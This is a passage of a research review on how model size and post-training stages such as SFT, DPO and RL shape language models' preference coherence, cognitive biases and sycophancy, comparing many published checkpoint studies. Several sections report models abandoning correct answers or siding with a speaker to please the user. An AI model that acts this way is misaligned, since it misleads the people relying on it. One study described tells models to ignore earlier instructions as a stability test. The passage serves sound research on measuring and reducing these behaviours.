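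They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score that ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More capable models tended to have lower cycle rates on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between the index and the logarithm of the cycle rate. They also tended to have stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 on Quora and 0.55 on GDPval.

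Position bias accounts for part of the fall in cycles. The researchers randomised which option came first and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always took the first option would effectively choose at random. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the Quora correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models. A rank-based version weakened to −0.43 and was no longer significant. On GDPval, the correlation was −0.25 across only 13 remaining models, which could easily be chance.

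Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but anyone comparing training stages has to distinguish the two causes.

This study has no base models either, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In their table of models, the six with the lowest scores on the index all answered without reasoning, while the six with the highest scores always reasoned or could decide to. The six models that the position-bias filter removed from the Quora analysis also answered without reasoning. The capability trend therefore partly reflects whether models reason, which is largely a difference in post-training and in how much computation they use to answer.

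The index is also a poor measure of model size. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but scores only two points higher. It also had the strongest position bias of any model in both experiments. Release date predicted the Quora cycle rate about as well as the index did, with a correlation of −0.69. Newer models tend to have newer data and longer post-training, whatever their size.

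### Models of the same size can differ widely

If size were the main cause of coherence, models of one size should get similar scores. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, provide some evidence against this, although they were studying something else, namely how to insert beliefs into a model with less damage. As a check for damage, they had models compare 500 items and fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. They then calculated a decisiveness score, which is the average over pairs of

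|2P(x over y) − 1|,

where P is the fitted probability. Multiplied by 100, as in the table, the score is 0 for a model that is indifferent between all the items and 100 for one that is certain about every pair.

| Model | Parameters | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, with the researchers' own post-training | 14 billion | 18 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | 33.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 32 billion | 61.3 |
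| Qwen3-14B, as released | 14 billion | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 84.8 |

The two versions of Qwen3-14B come from the same base model, but their scores differ by 47 points. The released version had Alibaba's full post-training. The other had extra training on web text and then on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. The two Olmo models also share a base model, and their scores differ by 28 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 20 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, though it uses only some of them for each token. It scores only 2.4 points higher than the released version of Qwen3-14B.

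These contrasts show that training can change this score substantially at a fixed model size. They don't show that it changes transitivity as much, because making the choice probabilities more extreme is enough to raise decisiveness. A pair with a probability of 0.6 contributes 20 to the average, but if training triples the log-odds, the same pair contributes 54. The prompt may also explain part of the Olmo gap. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the chat format and thinking tokens affected a separate test of the Think models' factual beliefs, and both could also have affected the models' choices.

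According to *your model organisms might be fried*, more capable models within a family have more coherent preferences by the measure it uses, but across families the trend is uneven among the strongest models. Most "model organisms", which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a particular flaw, had far less coherent preferences than the models they started from. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so model size can't explain the drop in coherence.

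A larger model does not always do better than a smaller one in the same family. On the value ladders that Ajayi and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher monotonicity score than the full-size GPT-5.4.

### What else varies with size

Developers don't necessarily give models of every size the same post-training. A large flagship model may get more reinforcement learning or better data than a small model meant to be cheap to run. If so, differences caused by post-training will look like effects of size when finished models are plotted against size. Wang and colleagues found that preferences over work tasks tended to be similar among weaker models and similar among stronger ones. They suggest that the two groups may have been trained differently, though they also say that some preferences may appear only as capability grows.

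Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make coherence appear to depend less on model size. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 this way, but trained the 27B version directly on text. Mazeika and colleagues include all three in their list of models. If the small versions inherited some coherence from their teacher, the family would show a smaller size effect than if Google had trained each model independently. A larger model can therefore influence a base model before post-training starts.

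Post-training raises benchmark scores, as DPO did for Tülu 3. A regression that controls for a benchmark score, in order to compare models of equal capability, therefore removes whatever part of the training stage's effect goes along with that rise.

Suppose DPO raises a coherence score by 0.10 and an exam score by 5 points. Suppose also that, among models at the same stage, each extra exam point goes with 0.01 more coherence. A regression that includes the exam score attributes 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 of the gain to the higher exam score and the other 0.05 to DPO. In effect, it compares the DPO model with a larger SFT model that has the same exam score. It therefore measures only the coherence that DPO adds beyond what its gain in capability would predict. To estimate the total effect of a stage, the researcher should control instead for the number of parameters, which post-training doesn't change.

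### Crossing every size with every stage

A design that separates the two effects tests every size of one family at every stage. The analysis can then use

Y = family + b·log(size) + stage + stage × log(size),

where Y is the coherence score. The family term is a constant that matters only when the data include several families. The coefficient b is the effect of size at the stage chosen as the baseline, usually the base model. Using the logarithm means that each doubling of the parameters adds the same amount. The stage term is the change from the baseline stage, and the last term, the interaction, allows that change to grow or shrink with size.

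In the first row of the invented example above, post-training adds 0.05 at both sizes, so the interaction is zero. In the second row, it adds 0.10 to the small model and 0.35 to the large one, so the interaction is positive, and b is zero because the two base models have the same score. The trend across chat models is identical in both rows.

The formula's stage term is easy to misread because it gives the effect of the stage only at the size where log(size) is zero. If the researcher enters sizes in billions of parameters, that size is 1 billion, which may not be in the data. Dividing every size by a mid-range size avoids this. With log₂(size/7), for example, the stage term gives the effect at 7 billion parameters.

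**Repeated training runs.** Training involves chance, as the spread between Tülu 3's SFT runs showed, and a checkpoint is the result of only one run. Asking it another thousand questions makes its score more precise but doesn't show how a second run would have turned out. Ideally, each combination of size and stage would have several runs, but few people can afford that for large models, and most developers publish one run of each. A model family with many sizes can partly substitute for repeated runs, because the scatter of scores around the fitted line gives a rough idea of the variation between runs.

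A chat model inherits the quirks of its base model, so their coherence scores aren't independent. Researchers can subtract the base model's score from the chat model's at each size, then fit a line to the differences plotted against log(size). The height of the line at a given size is the effect of the training stage at that size, and the slope is the interaction between stage and size.

Checkpoints of every size and training stage should be tested on the same pairs of outcomes. To reduce the number of queries, Mazeika and colleagues chose new pairs partly by how close a model's fitted utilities were, so each model answered a different set of questions. This works well for estimating one model's utilities but makes scores harder to compare between models. The ability to answer in the right format can also vary with size. If small base models put little probability on the answer letters and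 large ones put a lot, post-training will seem to help small models more, even if it has only taught them the format. Reporting the total probability on the answer letters for every size and stage would reveal this.

The coherence score also needs room to increase at every model size, because a ceiling can make a training stage's effect appear to depend on size. If the large model is close to the maximum score after SFT, DPO can noticeably raise only the small model's score.

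### Olmo 3 Think at two sizes

The gambling study by Ge and colleagues contains a small version of this design, with the 7 and 32 billion parameter Olmo 3 Think models each tested after SFT, DPO and RL. When the odds are stated, the prospect theory formula fits all six checkpoints almost perfectly, with correlations of 1.00, so neither size nor stage has any visible effect. Differences appear when the models have to infer the odds from past payoffs. The table gives the correlation between predicted and observed choice rates in that condition, with the mean squared error in brackets.

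| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B | 32B minus 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-SFT | 0.61 (0.097) | 0.95 (0.023) | +0.34 |
| Think-DPO | 0.96 (0.015) | 0.99 (0.003) | +0.03 |
| Think (after RL) | 1.00 (0.001) | 0.93 (0.032) | −0.07 |

The larger model fits much better after SFT, but the gap nearly closes after DPO. DPO raises the correlation by 0.35 at 7B and by 0.04 at 32B, so training stage and model size interact. With SFT as the baseline and size measured in doublings above 7 billion parameters, the size coefficient b is 0.155 per doubling. The interaction coefficient is −0.141 for DPO, which almost cancels the size effect, and −0.187 for the final checkpoint, which reverses it.

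A researcher who tested only the SFT checkpoints would conclude that size greatly affects this kind of consistency, while the final checkpoints alone would suggest that the smaller model is slightly better. Ge and colleagues note a size effect when open models choose from histories.

However, the interaction between model size and DPO depends on how the change is measured. The 32B model's correlation started at 0.95, so it could not have risen by 0.35. DPO reduced the error by a similar proportion at both sizes, 85% at 7B and 87% at 32B, so the interaction disappears on a proportional scale. Which scale is better depends on the question, but an interaction that appears on only one of them is weak evidence that DPO works differently in small models.

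The data also can't show how reliable any of these numbers are. The formula has six coefficients here (a constant, one for size, two for stages and two for interactions) and there are six correlations, so it fits them perfectly whatever they are and leaves nothing for estimating chance variation between training runs. With only two sizes, it's impossible to check whether the effect of size is linear in log(size), or whether it comes from some other difference between the two runs.

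The gambles also provide little independent evidence, because all the history questions derive from the same three pairs. A single pair that the 7B SFT model handled badly could account for much of its low correlation. The limit on answer length could also account for much of it, if that model reached the limit more often than the others.

The final row is the most puzzling, because the 32B model's error rose tenfold during RL, from 0.003 to 0.032. One run can't show whether RL caused this. Testing Olmo 3.1 Think, which continues the same 32B run, would show whether the poorer fit persists.

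### Families for the full design

Several developers have published enough checkpoints to do better than two sizes.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Public checkpoints at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | base, Instruct |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | base, instruction-tuned |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 (on Llama 3.1) | 8, 70, 405 | base, SFT, DPO, final |

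Qwen2.5 is the best place to start, since its seven sizes cover a 144-fold range and Mazeika and colleagues have already tested all seven Instruct versions. Testing the seven base versions on the same outcomes, with a prompt that works for both base and Instruct models, would give 14 scores to fit a formula with only four coefficients. The results would also distinguish between the three histories in the invented example. If the base models' scores rise with size as steeply as the Instruct models' do, the published trend existed before post-training. If the base models' scores don't change with size, post-training must have produced the trend.

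Alibaba released no checkpoints between the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, so researchers can't use it to separate the effects of individual post-training stages. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 include checkpoints from these stages but cover fewer model sizes. A sensible plan would be to use Qwen2.5 to test whether the combined effect of post-training depends on size, and then use OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 to find whether SFT, DPO or RLVR is responsible. In each family, the researcher would still have to check that the developer used the same data and number of training steps at every size. Otherwise, a difference between sizes in the effect of post-training could be due to a change in the training recipe.

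## Separating a stage from the data and recipe used in it

A public DPO checkpoint comes from one algorithm, one set of answer pairs, one starting checkpoint and one training run. If its choices are less consistent than those of the SFT checkpoint before it, any of the four could be responsible, so an apparent effect of DPO may be specific to that dataset. In *Principled Under Pressure*, two developers' recipes for the same Llama 3.1 base model gave different results. To find the cause, researchers can swap the data, change the order of the stages or repeat the training with new random seeds, while keeping everything else the same.

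### The same algorithm on different preference data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that models took on 11 topics during post-training. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with SFT, then with preference training using PPO (a standard RLHF algorithm), DPO or SimPO (a method similar to DPO that needs no reference checkpoint). At intervals, each model answered 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or were neutral.

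The choice of SFT data made a large difference. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues suspected this was because the chosen and rejected answers in those datasets usually take the same side. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the supportive one as chosen. The table shows how much the share of supportive answers on immigration changed for Llama 3 3B, starting from the WildChat checkpoint.

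| Algorithm | UltraFeedback (popular dataset) | Synthetic pairs that take opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

DPO changed this share least of the three algorithms on one dataset and most on the other, so neither result describes DPO in general. The algorithm matters too, because training on the same synthetic pairs with PPO had no effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT checkpoint, and a weaker penalty allowed more change. But PPO with UltraFeedback raised support by 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation. SimPO's increase on climate change was 0.27, which is hard to reconcile with their summary that popular preference data cause "minimal to no" drift.

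### Different values are not more consistent values

A model that switches from preferring the library to preferring the pool has changed its values, but its choices may be as transitive and stable as before. An average stance can't show whether a model's choices are consistent. If 60% of a model's answers on immigration are supportive, it might support immigration 60% of the time on every question, or always support it on some questions and always oppose it on others. The average stances in *Value Drifts* therefore show which stage changes a model's positions, but not which stage makes them more consistent.

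Studies of cognitive biases and sycophancy are more directly relevant to consistency, because they compare a model's answers to two versions of the same question. Liu and colleagues' experiments on political opinions mostly measure which group a model agrees with, though one part tests how easily its answers change. None of the studies in this section tests transitivity or utility fit.

### Swapping instruction data between base models

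*Instructed to Bias* found stronger biases in most instruction-tuned models than in their base models, but each base model was tuned on different data, so the study couldn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated them by training the original OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 biases. Each bias score, from −1 to 1, compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version that contains a biasing element.

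These are the scores for the framing effect. The last column gives the score of the model that the original developers made from the same base model and dataset.

| Base model and data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.47 | |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | |
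| T5, Flan | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Swapping the base model changes the mean by 0.36 to 0.39, while swapping the instruction data changes it by at most 0.05, so the base model seems to matter far more for this bias.

The last column weakens that conclusion. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.44, which is four times the average of the three new T5 models trained on Flan and higher than the original OLMo model's score. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained added weights (a method called LoRA) instead of the whole model. This lighter training recovered at least 85% of the original models' gains on MMLU, but it may have left more of the base model's biases in place than full training would have.

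Across all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source. They treated each model's bias scores as a point and used the silhouette score to check whether the points group better by base model or by instruction data. A silhouette score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The base model matters more than the data, but 0.104 is a weak separation. Two models from different bases were on average only 12% farther apart than two from the same base.

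The same pattern appeared in six fully trained models that other groups made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which suggests that the lighter training doesn't fully explain it. But "pretraining" here covers every difference between two base models. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that their pretraining text caused the difference.

### What a new random seed changes

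A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights. In the same experiment, the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 on the certainty effect. A researcher with only one run could report that tuning reversed this bias (the first run) or created it (the third). For status quo bias, the scores were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The models' MMLU scores were 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45, so a measure of consistency can be unstable even when an exam score is stable.

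Seed variation also limits what a small experiment can detect. Suppose a bias score has a standard deviation of 0.15 between seeds, which is typical of the less stable biases here, and a researcher trains three models on each of two datasets. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(0.15²/3 + 0.15²/3) = 0.12.

With so few runs, the difference would have to be about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. Most stage effects in earlier sections come from a single public run per stage.

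Averaging over seeds helps only partly. Across the biases, the three-seed averages correlated with the original models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Liu and colleagues repeated every sequence of stages in their opinion experiments with two more seeds, and their main finding held.

### Changing the order of the stages

Liu and colleagues trained three base models on different mixtures of two groups' survey answers, such as those of Democrats and Republicans, and compared five paths:

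- SFT only
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO (the RLVR algorithm)
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

The researchers measured how much each path exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model agrees with Democrats on 90% of the questions, the amplification is 0.2. This score counts only the model's most probable answer, which could create amplification by itself. With the same data, a model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question would count as agreeing with Democrats on all of them and score 0.3. They therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification.

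On questions that the training data covered, every path amplified the imbalance. The amplification was strong for SFT alone and for the two paths ending in DPO, and weaker for the two ending in GRPO. It was lowest when DPO came before GRPO but high when the order was reversed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of the stages matters.

However, only the last stage in this experiment used unbalanced data, so reversing DPO and GRPO also changed which algorithm learned from the imbalance. Comparing paths that end in the same stage avoids this problem. Adding DPO before GRPO reduced what GRPO learned from the unbalanced data, whereas adding GRPO before DPO still left strong amplification. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same. GRPO learns from differences in reward between samples, so it would then have little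 to learn from. If so, RLVR may appear to have little effect on preferences in a standard pipeline because it comes after DPO.

A model's starting point also affects how much a stage can change it. Liu and colleagues took eleven Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic and tried to make them neutral. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data worked for all of them. DPO on balanced data barely moved them, and the more extreme checkpoints needed data in which the other side's answers were a clear majority. For some checkpoints, no data mixture restored neutrality when the training path included GRPO. If a study finds little change at the DPO stage, the reason may be that SFT had already firmly set the model's preferences.

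In one part of the study, the researchers tested stability by telling each model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the other group's answer, then counting how often it switched. The table shows the share of answers that switched in models with two training stages.

| Leaning after the first stage | Ended up Democratic | Ended up Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 10% |
| Democratic | 14% | 6% |
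| Republican | 2% | 2% |

Models with similar final opinions differed greatly in how easily they switched sides, and those that had been neutral after the first stage switched most. One-sided early training may have made the other models more confident. A consistent training history probably doesn't explain the difference, since models that had changed sides during training were also hard to move. Switching in this test also involves following instructions, so a low rate could mean that a model follows them less well.

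### What later stages leave in place

An inconsistency in a finished model may come from a much earlier stage. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that respond to accidental features of a prompt. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Something about the wording triggered the contradiction, even though the model could do the sum.

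To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built a program that writes prompts, scores the replies and writes more prompts like the worst cases. For Tülu 3, 85% of the 75 prompts that the program kept made the model contradict the user without good reason. That isn't the rate in ordinary use, because the program was looking for failures. But the failures recurred when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, with an average failure rate in the tens of percent across most of their experiments.

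They traced several of the quirks they observed in the final Tülu 3 model to patterns in its SFT data. They report that these patterns persist through the later stages and that RL does not trivially remove them. A researcher who had only the final checkpoint might attribute to RL a quirk that was already present after SFT.

Pretraining can also affect preference training through the reward model, which developers usually build from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, such as achievement and power, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as love and friendship. The difference remained when the preference data and training method were the same, so using the same data for two model families doesn't guarantee the same reward. Like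 *Value Drifts*, the paper provides evidence about which values a model favours, not about how consistent they are.

### Sycophancy at the DPO stage

Sycophancy, or changing an answer to suit the user's opinion, is the inconsistency that researchers have studied with the most thorough data swaps. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B Instruct abandoned correct answers more than twice as often after DPO as after SFT. They then repeated the DPO stage with different data.

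Nearly half of Olmo 3's answer pairs combine a chosen answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Almost all the others come from a pool of 23 models whose answers GPT-4.1 compared. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer when a user objected without suggesting a different answer.

| Starting checkpoint | Further training | Correct answers abandoned |
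|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 SFT | none | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | DPO, official data | 31.6% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | DPO, GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | DPO, strong–weak Qwen3 pairs only | 38.1% |
| Olmo 3 SFT | SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | none | 11.4% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | DPO, official data | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | DPO, same prompts with strong–weak Qwen3 pairs | 27.0% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | DPO, Olmo 3's official data | 28.6% |

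The Tülu 3 rows are the clearest evidence in this section that a stage's effect can depend on its data. Starting from the same checkpoint and prompts, DPO reduced sycophancy with one set of answers and more than doubled it with another.

The algorithm still contributes, because SFT on the chosen answers alone had less than half the effect of DPO. Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers raised the sycophancy rate to between 32% and 45%. These results make sense if the model learns the difference between the two source models. For pairs like these, the score that best explains the labels is ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected source models give to answer y. Of the two source models, Qwen3 32B gave in only 13.6% of the time, but that was 22.5 times the rate of Qwen3 0.6B. DPO increased this difference until the trained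 model was more sycophantic than either source.

To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained models on 15 pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Their error bars account for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain the result, because the same pattern appeared across so many pairs and two different starting checkpoints.

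Filtering out bad examples wouldn't have fixed the data. Among about 260,000 pairs, the researchers found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of these rewarded the model for wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most suspicious didn't lower the sycophancy rate, and 75,000 random strong–weak pairs were enough to reproduce the official checkpoint's rate. Reversing the labels removed almost all the sycophancy but cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 58% to 39%, partly because longer answers ran into the test's length limit.

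### A second study blames the earlier stages

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on the base, SFT, preference-trained and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. One test challenges the model's correct answers to mathematics and medical questions, another checks whether it agrees with the opinions of a user who has just described their beliefs, and the third scores its advice for flattery and evasion.

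Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises in pretraining and SFT.

That percentage makes the early stages look more important than they are. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would agree about 50% of the time, so only agreement above 50% is a sign of sycophancy. Olmo 3 scored 71.6% as a base model, 79.6% after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after RL. The score after SFT was 85% of the final score, but its excess over 50% was only 68% of the final excess. RL added 11.7 points, the most of any post-training stage.

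The base model results are also less certain. In the advice test, only 15% to 36% of the Olmo 3 base model's answers were coherent, depending on the question set. The base models answered in plain text, while the later checkpoints used their chat templates.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that DPO's effect on factual answers was an increase in Olmo 3 and a decrease in Tülu 3. They conflict on the size of the increase in Olmo 3, which Blank and colleagues measured at 19 points and Yang and colleagues at 3.3.

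The wording of the objections probably explains much of this. Every objection in the second study's factual test includes a specific wrong answer for the model to give. The first study's main results come from objections such as "Are you sure?", which suggest no alternative, but Blank and colleagues also tried six that name a wrong option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model gave up.

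| Checkpoint | Blank: no answer suggested | Blank: wrong answer suggested | Yang: wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 | 60.5 |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 | 63.8 |
| Olmo 3 final | 33.0 | 94.5 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 | 45.1 |
| Tülu 3 final | 5.3 | 65.7 | 45.7 |

After SFT, Olmo 3 gives in almost every time the user suggests a wrong answer, so DPO can hardly raise that rate. Both studies' findings therefore hold for their own tests. SFT had already produced a model that adopts a user's wrong answer, and DPO produced one that gives up its own answer under vaguer pressure.

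A ceiling can't explain the whole conflict, because Olmo 3's SFT score in the second study was only 60.5%. The studies also used different questions. Blank and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that all their models had answered correctly, while Yang and colleagues tested each checkpoint on the questions it had answered correctly. Half of the challenges in the second study also came before the model had answered in that conversation. Testing both kinds of objection on one fixed set of questions would show how much of the conflict comes from the wording.

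Yang and colleagues also argue from the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that is associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In Olmo 3, preference examples activated it somewhat more on average than SFT examples did, but the model saw 17 times as many SFT examples. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the data swaps show that DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, not from how sycophantic the answers are on average.

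Preference training may also contribute indirectly to sycophancy that a model learns during SFT. Yang and colleagues point out that preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data and may have passed on their sycophancy. Opinion experiments by Liu and colleagues show that this kind of transfer is possible. Small models trained on a politically biased model's answers to ordinary tasks, including school mathematics problems, picked up its political leaning.

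### The same dispute from both sides

One test in the second study is close to a test of framing. It uses 1,591 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dispute appears once as the original poster told it and once from the other person's point of view. Readers had judged that the original poster was not at fault, so a model that clears the narrator in both versions is probably siding with whoever is speaking.

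Olmo 3 cleared both people in 98.6% of disputes as a base model, 81.1% after SFT, 87.6% after DPO and 87.5% after RL. The figures for Tülu 3 were 76.3%, 97.5%, 99.4% and 99.7%. SFT therefore seems to have made Olmo 3 more consistent and Tülu 3 less consistent, while DPO made both slightly less consistent.

But a model that always answered "not at fault" would clear both people every time, and the base models did give nearly the same verdict whatever the post said. SmolLM3's base model usually answered "at fault", so it cleared both people in only 0.1% of disputes and looked almost free of sycophancy. The changes from base to SFT may show only that the models started or stopped favouring one label. A fairer test would ask half of the questions about the other person's fault, so that a fixed answer wouldn't always favour the speaker.
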